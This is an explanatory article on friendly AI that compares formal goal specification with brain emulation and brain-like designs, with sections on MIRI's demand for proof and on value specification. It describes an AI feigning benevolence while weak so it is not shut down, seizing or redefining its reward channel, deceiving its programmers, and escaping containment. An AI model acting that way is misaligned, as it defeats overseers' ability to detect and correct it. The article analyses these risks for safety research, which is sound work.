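# Friendly superintelligence: formal specification or a model of the human brain

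## The two proposals and the terms of the dispute

Friendly artificial intelligence, or friendly AI, is a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person, whose aims are, and remain, good for people. The American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. From about 2001, he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, argued that such a machine would require a design whose good aims its builders could state exactly and, ideally, prove would last. Critics asked why the Institute did not start from the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists. Some meant copying a particular person's brain into software, while others meant building a new machine that works on the brain's principles.

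A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Most writing on friendly AI assumes that one would arise through self-modification: an AI rewrites its own program or builds a successor, and each new version is better at making the next. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, call the system that starts this process a "seed AI". They assume that humans can make its goals safe only before it becomes a superintelligence, either when they build the seed or while it is growing.

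A formal specification is a statement, in mathematics or code, of what a system must do or aim at, exact enough to reason from. For a system that pursues goals, it is often a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the system acts to make as high as possible. For example, a route planner's program contains a line that scores each route by travel time, with shorter trips scoring higher. Anyone who reads that line knows what the program is for, even without knowing which road it will pick. An experienced taxi driver may choose the same roads, but nobody can find such a line by examining her brain.

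### The Singularity Institute and safety by design

According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI, but Yudkowsky later began to worry about the dangers, and this concern became the Institute's focus. Bailey (2007) covered the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, for Reason magazine. His article, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans.

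In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Its mission stayed the same, though its priorities were moving toward technical research. The Institute deliberately chose a bland name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication first.

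Between 2001 and 2010, the definition of friendly AI changed from one based on conduct to one based on motivation. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky added that the term implied no particular internal mechanism, and gave a copy of the human friendship instincts as an example of one it did not imply. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defined it as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The change matters for anyone who favours modelling the brain. Software that behaved like a kind person would meet the 2001 definition for as long as it behaved kindly, but it would meet the 2010 definition only if its kindness survived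 whatever changes it made to its own mind, which is much harder to know.

The Institute treated safety as a problem of designing the AI's goals, largely because it had ruled out the alternatives. Yudkowsky would not accept any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a solution might work well for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could contain an advanced AI by force.

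The danger that Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind was indifference. People need scarce resources to stay alive, and a powerful system with some unrelated goal might find other uses for them. Such a system might also imitate benevolence while it was weak, because people who saw through it would shut it down, so good behaviour in the early days would be poor evidence. For the same reason they had no interest in an extra "conscience module" that restrains a machine from doing what it prefers. They wanted to pick, out of an enormous space of possible minds, one that prefers to be friendly. (Why they also wanted a proof that they had picked correctly is a further argument.)

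This reasoning does not exclude the brain. In the same paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "stable brain emulations" among the research programmes worth starting. Neuroscientists would investigate emulating particular people whose motivations are known, evolutionary theorists would study how to prevent dangerous evolutionary dynamics, and social scientists would work on the laws that emulations would need. The paper also suggested that an AI might learn what people value partly by scanning human brains, which would make the brain a source of evidence about values, whatever the AI itself runs on. The Institute had therefore considered the brain, contrary to the popular picture, though its own main effort went into the other approach.

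### Three routes

Barrett and Baum set out the possible origins of a superintelligence in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how separate failures, such as those in a nuclear plant, could combine to cause an accident. They assigned no probabilities because they thought most of the numbers were too uncertain. The part on building a seed AI draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and has two main branches.

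One branch is AI of novel design, in which at least part of the design does not come from the human brain. Barrett and Baum include in this branch both AI with roughly human ability in every respect and AI that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. The other branch is whole brain emulation, which reproduces the entire brain. Neuromorphic AI, which takes some of its workings from the brain and some from elsewhere, belongs to novel design, although Barrett and Baum also describe it as a partial brain emulation.

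That placement makes sense if the routes are sorted by how much of the design is new, but neuromorphic AI should count as a third route if they are sorted by the goals the finished system will have.

In *de novo AI with a formal specification*, designers write down a goal and build a system that pursues it, without using the brain as a model.

*Whole brain emulation* is software that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Developers scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital description and run that description on a computer. They don't write down any goals, because the emulation takes its goals from the person whose brain was scanned.

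*Brain-like AI*, which many authors call neuromorphic, uses the brain's learning principles or its drives without copying any individual. Barrett and Baum suggest that such a system could have human patterns of cognition but lack human motivations, which could make safe goals harder to achieve. A partial likeness to humans may therefore not make it even partly as safe as a copied person.

A novel design does not have to come with a specification, either. Barrett and Baum treat how to make an AI's goals safe as a separate question from what type of machine it is, and they find two camps. One wants mathematical proof before launch, for instance that the goals will stay fixed while the AI improves itself. The other would shape the goals as the system grows, with a trainer giving reward and punishment, somewhat as parents bring up a child. This requires the system to grow slowly enough for people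 to step in, and it might allow an earlier launch. The first camp answers that a system raised this way might look safe in training and turn out to be unsafe outside it. Today's language models fit neither the specification proposal nor the brain proposal, because engineers adjust the numbers in a network on data until it behaves as they want, without copying a brain or writing the aims into a specification.

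### What "algorithmic" does and does not distinguish

Both the specified design and a brain emulation running on a computer are algorithmic, since an algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, a technology journal, AI research and whole brain emulation both assume that the mind is a computer. Someone who rejects that assumption has at least as much reason to object to emulation as to the Singularity Institute's approach.

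The economist Robin Hanson explains the difference better in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. He argues that both approaches require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. For ordinary AI, they must understand the whole brain well enough to find algorithms that do nearly everything useful that it does. For an emulation, they need to understand only the brain cell, which takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If they model the cell correctly and connect billions of these models as the scan shows, the emulation should be able to think without anyone having explained how thinking works.

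Emulation is attractive because programmers could copy a mind without understanding it, but this also worried the Institute. The programmers could know every line of their code and still not know what the emulated person wants, because the code describes cells and the wants are somewhere in the pattern of connections. The important difference is therefore between a design whose aims somebody wrote down and understands and a structure that somebody copied without necessarily understanding its aims.

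### The exchange of September 2009

A commenter argued for starting from the brain in *Open Thread September 2009* (2009) on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky and others interested in friendly AI wrote. The commenter had read the Institute's research goals and thought its approach was exclusively logic-based, like that of John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who wanted machines to reason in formal logic. They asked why anyone would work from almost pure theory, which looked to them like reinventing the wheel, when the brain was already a very good model to start from.

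One answer was that a brain-based design would be harder to reason about. Suppose somebody proposes an improvement to a working prototype. The change might make the prototype smarter, break it, give it a subtle bias, or make it try to kill you. To tell which, you need to know how the parts interact and why, because you can't rely on trial and error when one of the trials may be fatal.

The questioner did not see the difficulty, assuming that nobody could build a replica of the brain without knowing how it works. The reply was that people can, since human reproduction makes brains without any such understanding, and an emulation requires only the dynamics of the brain's lowest-level components. Even knowing how a program works does not guarantee knowing what it will produce. For example, a programmer can understand exactly how a program computes pi without knowing the quadrillionth digit.

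The pi example is correct, but it does not by itself support the Institute's position, because nobody can know a formally specified AI's outputs in advance either. With a specification, however, the makers know the AI's aim, which they would not know from copying a brain. The claim about reproduction is less certain when applied to software. A later post, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, disputes that anyone will upload a brain before working out how it functions. If the post is right, emulation will take longer, but its makers will understand more of what they have made.

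The two sides were also partly talking about different things. The questioner wanted to replicate the brain's architecture and correct its worst cognitive errors along the way, not make an exact copy of a random brain. That is brain-like AI, whereas the remarks about reproduction and low-level components are about emulation. The argument about the prototype is the one that counts against the questioner's actual plan. You can copy a brain without understanding it, but correcting it requires understanding, because you can hardly be sure that removing one flaw from a partly understood system won't add another. The questioner's defence was that errors missed in a brain-based design would be missed in any other design too, given the same amount of time. That is possible, but it assumes that errors are equally easy to find in every kind of structure, which was the point in dispute.

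The participants also disagreed about whether a model of the human brain would be friendly. Commenters objected that a working, improved brain does not come with the right preferences, and that making something overwhelmingly powerful without them would be suicide. The questioner replied that most people spend most of their lives peacefully. Another commenter answered that they do so among rough equals, and pointed to how people behave when they can treat others as they like without fear of retribution. The questioner cited ordinary hierarchies that benefit both sides, but no one in the exchange offered data. Evidence of good human conduct comes almost entirely from people whom others could resist or punish, so it is a weak guide to whether a person with superhuman power would behave well or badly.

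Commenters also criticized the Institute's own method. One compared it to looking for lost keys where the light is better. Given the record of correctness proofs in computer science, this commenter doubted that provably friendly AI was possible and feared that the attempt would only let a military or a business get to AI first. Another argued that few programs are simple enough to prove much about, so engineers test them intensively instead, and that people run companies without understanding their employees' brains. The reply was that ordinary testing assumes you survive the failures. The defender of testing then suggested running the tests in a sealed environment, arguing that humans build prisons for other humans and those mostly work. But prisons work because the guards are collectively stronger than the prisoners. The commenter expected smart machines to do the guarding, but somebody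 would first have to make those machines trustworthy.

The questioner also made the fair point that a logic-based AI and a brain-based one would both need testing, and that it was not clear how formal logic would avoid the danger.

### Four questions to ask of each route

Much of the confusion in that thread came from arguing about several things at once. It helps to ask four questions about each route separately.

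The system's goals might come from a written statement, from the character of the person whose brain was scanned, or from drives that engineers chose to imitate. Whether the goals last is a separate question, since a machine that starts with excellent aims may change them when it rewrites itself. A third question is how anyone could check its behaviour. They could prove things about its design or test samples of its conduct, and for an emulation they could also examine the past life of the person it copies.

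Barrett and Baum, following Bostrom, expect emulation to need less of an intellectual breakthrough than a novel design would, and to rely more on technological capability. Even so, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes human-scale emulation within our lifetime as "a monumental task", and only a few hundred researchers worldwide are working on it.

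## Why the Singularity Institute wanted proof

At first, the Singularity Institute did not demand proof. *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's near-book-length plan of June 2001, described perfect software as software whose designers know it to be perfectly reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to a non-programmer. But this description was part of a list of things to wish for before the compromises begin, which also included a user interface that is "both telepathic and precognitive". Yudkowsky planned to discuss the kinds of safeguards an engineer would use when expecting errors, including layers of mistake detection, injunctions and a hardware "flight recorder". He also worried that the programmers might be wrong about ethics. He wrote that a perfect friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if one programmer had misjudged what was friendly, and a "truly perfect" one would do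 it even if they all had.

By January 2005, Yudkowsky had included proof in his definition of friendliness. His mailing-list message *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005) defined it as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is a system that steers the world toward some target. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change, just as a chess bishop that starts on a white square always stays on white squares. The AI would do part of the proving, because its builders would write their model of the AI into its code and ask it to verify that code.

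In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a chapter to replace *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, quotes him calling it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Oxford University Press published the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), in a 2008 book. In the chapter, Yudkowsky raises proof in reply to people who say that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could always rewrite its own code. He claims only that formal proof is "one way" an AI might stay knowably stable in its goals. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues again wrote only that strong guarantees "may" be possible. Critics often argued against a stronger claim, which some of the Institute's supporters did make, that any advanced AI built without a proof would kill everyone.

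### Aims rather than outcomes

The argument starts from the premise that outcomes cannot be proved. Someone inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have shown that it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but might have found that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

No general method can determine an arbitrary program's aims, or even whether it multiplies correctly. Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers still make chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer doesn't need a theory of what every possible structure can bear. She needs to design one bridge that she knows will carry at least 30 tons. The Institute wanted to design minds the same way. Using a scanned brain would rule out that choice, because evolution and one person's life have already settled its structure, and neither process favours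 structures that are easy to reason about.

Unlike the outside world, a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic. The same program with the same data goes through the same steps. So it may be possible to prove what goal a program on a chip pursues and how it will rewrite itself, even though nobody can prove that its plans will work. Transistors do sometimes fail, so under the approach in the 2005 message, the designers would include a probability of transistor error in their model and require that no single flipped bit could destroy the system. Yudkowsky's example of such engineering was K. Eric Drexler's design for a molecular-scale computer part, with a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

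Yudkowsky's precedent for this kind of proof was chip design. Chip makers use formal proof when a chip has 155 million transistors and can't be patched later. A person chooses the intermediate results to aim for, a theorem-proving program works out the steps between them, and a simple checker verifies every step. A human reading a proof of ten billion steps would probably miss a mistake, but the checker is as reliable on the last step as on the first. In 2006 theorem-proving programs could not find such proofs alone, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. Yudkowsky hoped that an advanced AI would combine a mathematician's ability to find a proof with the checker's reliability, and apply both to its own code.

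### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

One problem with relying on tests is that an AI can pass them all for the wrong reason. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* retells Yudkowsky's example, in which researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of forest without tanks. The network sorts all 100 correctly, but this does not even suggest that it will sort new photographs correctly. The story is doubtful as history, but the argument does not depend on it. Tests on a weak AI show only how it behaves while people can still switch it off. A much stronger AI would face choices that never came up in the tests.

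Self-modification makes this worse because an AI could damage its own goals by mistake. Gandhi didn't want to kill people, so he would have refused a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI with good aims would likewise try to keep them, but it might not correctly foresee what a rewrite would do. If a plan in the outside world fails, the AI can correct its picture of the world and try again, but if a rewrite damages its goals, the resulting AI has no reason to want the old ones back. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an AI might have to make a million code changes in a row without one catastrophe.

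Suppose each rewrite independently has a probability *p* of ruining the goals. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per rewrite | Goals survive 10,000 rewrites | Goals survive 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | about 99% | about 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 99.99% | about 99% |

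A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent in most human work, but it is far too high for a superintelligence. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

The result also depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 chance reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether the AI has a sound method for checking its rewrites. Then all the rewrites succeed or fail together, and the chance of survival is 99.9% whether there are ten of them or a million. The failure rate might also drop as the AI gets better at the work. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with every rewrite, the goals would have about a 99.8% chance of surviving, however long the process went on. So repeated rewriting makes a small chance of error fatal only if that chance arises afresh each time and doesn't shrink fast enough. An AI that changed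 itself by trial and error could easily be in that position.

A proof removes most of the new risk at each rewrite, but its premises may be false. If *q* is the chance that some premise is false, and a false premise is always fatal, the goals survive with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which can't exceed 1 − *q* however small *p* becomes. The 2005 message gives some idea of how large *q* might be. Yudkowsky wanted a formal way to check that the invariant matched what the programmers had meant, and he hoped it could do so with "say, 90% probability". That was an aspiration rather than an estimate, but taken at face value it leaves one chance in ten that the AI protects the wrong goal through every rewrite. A 90% chance of protecting the right goal would be far better than 0.005%, but lower than most people would expect from a proof.

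### Building what nobody understands

The demand for proof was part of a broader demand for understanding. In his essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, first published on 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people who want to make real progress on intelligence have to understand what they are trying to make. This is a direct objection to the view that we should imitate the brain because whatever produces intelligence must be in there somewhere.

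Yudkowsky's chapter had already compared hopes of this kind to alchemy. An alchemist could explain why he wanted gold, but not why his recipe should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Yudkowsky thought some early AI researchers were in the same position when they expected training to make layers of simple artificial neurons intelligent. He feared that later researchers would make the same mistake about friendliness. They might combine algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how the combination worked, and still feel sure that the result would be kind. He added that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if the builders recognize their ignorance.

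One reader of the essay objected that people can build things they don't understand, since machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody can explain and that outperform the alternatives. The reader was right, and today's language models are a much stronger example than any available in 2008. But being able to build a program or copy a brain without understanding it doesn't mean people can trust the result.

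### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, and in 2008 the Institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. After the Institute's supporters filled his blog with comments saying that his work would kill everybody, he replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The title refers to the idea that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race.

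Goertzel could not find a clear argument for requiring proof anywhere, so he assembled one. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift away from respecting them. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it may well improve itself too fast for anyone to step in (a "hard takeoff"). A hard takeoff from a design that isn't provably friendly will very probably end badly.

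He found the point about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted everything else. Human values have changed a great deal over history without collapsing, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. In the meantime, he wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and then decide whether to go further.

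The essay does not address the argument from cumulative failure, which is the Institute's best support for the claim about how a hard takeoff would end. But that argument holds only if the failure rate does not fall over many rewrites, and whether that is true of real systems is the kind of question Goertzel hoped to answer with experiments. His plan is sensible if early systems stay too weak to take off during the study, and reckless otherwise.

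Two years later, Goertzel put his complaint to Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He recalled that after the essay appeared, a member of the Institute's staff had promised him a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but never produced one. Muehlhauser replied, "I have the same complaint." He wished that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had written a careful philosophical paper ten years earlier, and offered a newer one he had co-written. Goertzel mostly agreed with it, but pointed out that it defended only the general view that superhuman AI could well arrive and could be disastrous. It did not argue that a provably friendly AI was feasible. As of March 2012, the Institute still had not published the argument Goertzel had asked for.

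### What "provably" could mean

Goertzel also complained that the Institute's side rarely explained what it meant by "provably". A mathematical proof applies to a physical machine only under assumptions, so "provably safe" might just mean safe according to mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He asked who that party would be. Physicists might also revise the laws the proof relied on. He gave the example of aliens waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating it, which no theorem could rule out.

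The 2005 message answers part of this. It promises continued friendliness given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer said they would. The aliens are then beside the point, because the theorem concerns what the AI tries to do and not what happens to it. New physics would matter less than Goertzel suggests, too, because a chip that meets its specification goes on meeting it when the textbooks change. (An AI that moved to hardware of its own invention would need a new specification and a new proof.)

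His doubts about the goal are harder to answer. People know what "safe" and "friendly" mean mostly through experience and empathy, and he saw no way to turn that into a goal precise enough to use in a theorem. He thought extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for getting human values into an AI, was science fiction. Yudkowsky had seen the same gap. In 2005 he gave the example of a machine provably devoted to maximising its "reward channel", by which the programmers mean a big green button. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it can easily increase, and still satisfy the formal definition. The theorem would be true, but the builders would have "proved something unhelpful". Later versions of the programme have the same gap. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI, but their systems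 would provably satisfy "human-specified requirements", which people can get wrong.

In the dialogue, Goertzel also doubted that a highly intelligent machine of realistic size could run on explicit goals alone, because pursuing them takes a lot of computation. Much of its behaviour might come from implicit processes, and its goals might drift as it interacted with the world. GOLEM, his own design for an AI that keeps its goals, needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he is right, the finished machine may have no explicit goal for a proof to cover. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view and said that the Institute had none for the opposite view.

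### Karnofsky's objection and the case for testing

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Institute in 2012. His first objection, which the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprints, assumes that the Institute builds a superintelligence, writes what it believes is an airtight argument that the machine's utility function is friendly, and has 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. Even then, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute switched the machine on.

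Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number, but he gave several reasons. One came from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof, or their formal definition of security, was wrong. This still happened after decades of research, and friendliness looked harder to formalise than security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might express their values correctly and find that the values themselves were catastrophic. Or the utility function might be fine while the AI's model of the world was wrong, in a way that showed only after it had changed a great deal. The guarantee that Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for would not prevent harm in that last case, because it covers only what an agent tries to do "given its knowledge".

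These reasons reflected a general view that complex engineering plans usually fail without feedback. Karnofsky thought the Institute was preparing to place the world's largest bet on a theory that no experiments supported. Commenters in the 2009 exchange had likewise argued for testing over proof. One defender of the Institute now answered that an attempt at friendly AI might fail, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly one. This is a good reply to a proposal to do nothing, but Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool rather than as an agent that acts on the world by itself. The reply therefore works against him only if tools are no safer than agents. Other commenters worried that an attempt that nearly succeeded could be worse than none, since an AI with a detailed model of human values but one sign reversed might produce something worse than extinction.

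The case for proof doesn't require skipping tests, and another commenter doubted that anyone had ever advocated it. A cryptography researcher on LessWrong recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that was found to be false after a student tried to implement it. The disagreement was over what to do when a test fails. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires, such as a mechanism that halts the AI when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers, but only as a signal to abandon the whole approach. He thought that people who planned to fix the fault and carry on would get themselves killed. He pointed out that a tripwire has to survive the AI rewriting itself, so the AI needs goals that make it prefer being suspended when the tripwire is triggered. He called that a hard open problem.

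The commenter who favoured many imperfect layers replied that an AI is less likely to defeat two safeguards than one. That is correct unless the safeguards fail together, and an opponent expected a superhuman AI to find the single weakness they shared. Independent failures would support ordinary safety engineering here, although they had supported proof in the argument about rewrites. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how independent either kind of failure was.

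### Whether the theory would be ready in time

Even a sound theory is useless if somebody else builds the AI first. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Sotala and a co-author, argued that a team willing to use imperfect methods would have a decisive lead over one that insisted on theory. People at the Institute had told them that work on friendliness would put the Institute ahead, because it involves the same basic design decisions as work on intelligence. Sotala and the co-author doubted this. A mathematically ideal design has to take shortcuts before it can run on a real computer, so the machine somebody builds will differ from the one in the proof and will need ordinary safety measures anyway.

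They illustrated the choice with invented numbers. They would prefer a 40% chance of achieving a method that was 40% safe to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying these figures favors the imperfect method, 16% to 10%.

Yudkowsky rejected the figures in the comments. He said the central idea of friendly AI was to avoid a fresh, independent chance of failure each time the AI rewrites itself, not to achieve perfect safety, because over a billion rewrites any such chance adds up to near-certain disaster. He thought a chance of success that looked like 40% to someone who hadn't worked through the details was actually about zero. He is right that the 40% means very little if each rewrite carries its own risk, but otherwise his estimate is as unsupported as the one he rejected. His answer also didn't address the race, since the difficulty of making a heuristic AI safe doesn't slow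 down the people building one.

Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows how far the theory still had to go. It records a discussion between Karnofsky and the Institute, by then renamed MIRI. The strategy in October 2013 was to bring together people who could map all the remaining theoretical problems, and to find enough money to pay them. When Karnofsky asked what would happen next, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

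## Writing the goal down

Even a perfect proof that an AI will keep its goal is of little use unless someone has specified a good goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification was fairly straightforward in theory. He thought it was harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to find a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out the human species. His examples of dangerous frameworks included a reward button, much like the green one in his 2005 message, that leads an AI to fill the solar system with ever larger stored totals of its reward.

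### Rewarding happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made one of the earliest concrete proposals for an AI's goal in 2001. He restated it in four steps in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). The AI recognizes human happiness and unhappiness, combines everyone's happiness into a single number by some formula, gives heavy weight to future happiness, and learns whatever behaviour keeps the number high in the long run. Unhappiness counts for more than happiness. For example, if each point of unhappiness counted double, an action that gave one person three points of happiness and another person two points of unhappiness would score minus one, and the AI would avoid it.

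Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy, and cover the solar system with them. The AI learns a rule from a limited set of training examples, and that rule may give a molecule-sized face, which is much easier to make, the same score as a smiling person.

Hibbard replied that this assumes a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary human at distinguishing people from dolls and drawings. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own proposal relied on a system that would respond when people scream, and asked why that system could read emotions reliably when others could not.

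The second point is fair, but the first confuses what a machine can recognize with what it is trying to achieve. A superintelligence could know that the faces are not people and still make them, if its builders had frozen the detector that scores its success at an earlier stage and that detector gives the faces a high score. Language models now use the word "happy" much as people do, which helps with recognition but doesn't by itself determine what a system pursues. The builders could let the detector improve as the machine learns, but then the machine has an incentive to influence what counts as an improvement. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this conflict between learning new values and acting on present ones. It describes an agent that maximizes one utility function before a switch and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch.

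Hibbard acknowledged a mistake in a September 2012 note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, which appears in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings. By then he was working on a different kind of goal. In a May 2012 paper, he defined an agent's utility in terms of its model of the outside world, so that the agent would expect little value from deluding itself and choose not to. The Singularity Institute gave another of his 2012 papers a safety prize, and he became a research associate there that December.

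*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise sets aside machines that only maximize reward, because they may seize control of their own reward signal, and considers machines that value states of the world. This addresses the reward button problem but not the smiley face problem, because an agent whose utility function counts smiles will approve of a solar system full of smiley faces even when it has an accurate picture of it.

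### The price of a missing term

A superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, which may differ from what they intended. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* gives the example of a machine told to cure cancer by finding some process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. Cremating the patient would satisfy that instruction. The programmer can add that the patient must survive, and then that the patient must stay conscious, but cannot know when the list of requirements is complete.

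Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty by supposing that what people care about is a sum of perhaps 245 terms, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Somebody who writes ten commandments for an AI gives it, at best, slightly wrong versions of the first ten terms. Those errors are bad enough, but the AI will also ignore the other 235 terms completely. He compared the result to the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but care nothing for their liberty.

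Leaving one value in 245 out of an AI's goal can lose much more than 1/245 of the total value. In a small example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between safety and liberty, and each is worth the square root of the number of units spent on it. With both terms in its goal, the AI spends 50 on each, for a total value of about 14.1. If the programmers forget liberty, it spends all 100 on safety, and the total falls to 10. The last unit it takes away from liberty adds only about 0.05 to safety, whereas people would have valued that unit of liberty at 1. The AI still makes the trade because its goal gives liberty no value.

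The total value in this example falls only to 10, because safety is still worth having without liberty. If people value the two only in combination, the right formula multiplies them, and the total falls to zero. The argument holds only if the forgotten thing competes with the rest for resources and the AI is powerful enough to take the last unit. A weak system with the same goal might do little harm, which is one reason testing it would not reveal the omission.

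People may not have a utility function to copy. According to *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a leading theory of choice holds that three systems in the brain value the same options differently and all influence the decision. The post suggests that on reflection people might reject two of these systems and keep the third, which looks more like a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that several standard methods for training AI on human feedback still assume that preferences fit such a function. It also lists a related assumption, that an AI serving many people should maximize their combined preferences.

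### Carbon atoms and the ontology problem

A goal can also fail because it refers to things that the AI's model of the world no longer includes. Researchers call this the ontology problem. An ontology is the list of basic things that exist according to a theory.

Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamond. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others, so the programmer writes a goal that counts such atoms. The AI's model of the world is a list of atoms with their types, positions and bonds, so a few lines of code can count the right ones. Later the AI discovers that quantum field theory predicts the results of its experiments better. Its new model has no list of atoms for the code to go through. The basic objects are fields that fill all of space, and what the old model represented as an atom is a fairly stable pattern in them.

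The utility function U takes old descriptions of the world as input, but the AI now plans with new ones. It needs a translation φ from new descriptions to old ones so that it can calculate U(φ(new description)). For a diamond ring, any sensible translation gives the same answer. But a quantum state can combine a situation in which a bond exists with one in which it doesn't, and one translation might count half a bond there while another counts none. Physics doesn't determine which translation the programmer meant, because the programmer never thought about it. The AI will look for whatever exotic state of matter gets the highest count under whichever translation it uses.

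Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, uses the example of mass in special relativity. An object has one mass in Newton's physics, but in relativity an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram that moves at 60% of the speed of light also has a "relativistic mass" of 1.25 kilograms. The object satisfies a rule to keep its mass below 1.1 kilograms if "mass" means rest mass, but breaks the rule if it means relativistic mass.

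A friendly goal would depend on much vaguer words than "mass", such as "person". If the goal were to protect people, and a person were defined as a kind of living body, it would be unclear whether the goal covered emulated people, and a superintelligence may well be able to make billions of them.

### Extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what people would want instead of listing what they value. In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". A procedure for estimating volition would start with knowledge of Fred, perhaps including a complete readout of his brain state, and add facts he lacks.

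For the whole of humanity, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The AI models each living person's mind in enough detail to predict how that person's opinions would change.
2. It estimates what they would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". *Normative Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
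3. It takes into account the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. The killing is then not part of his volition.
4. It lets the modelled people influence one another, since nobody's opinions develop in a padded cell.
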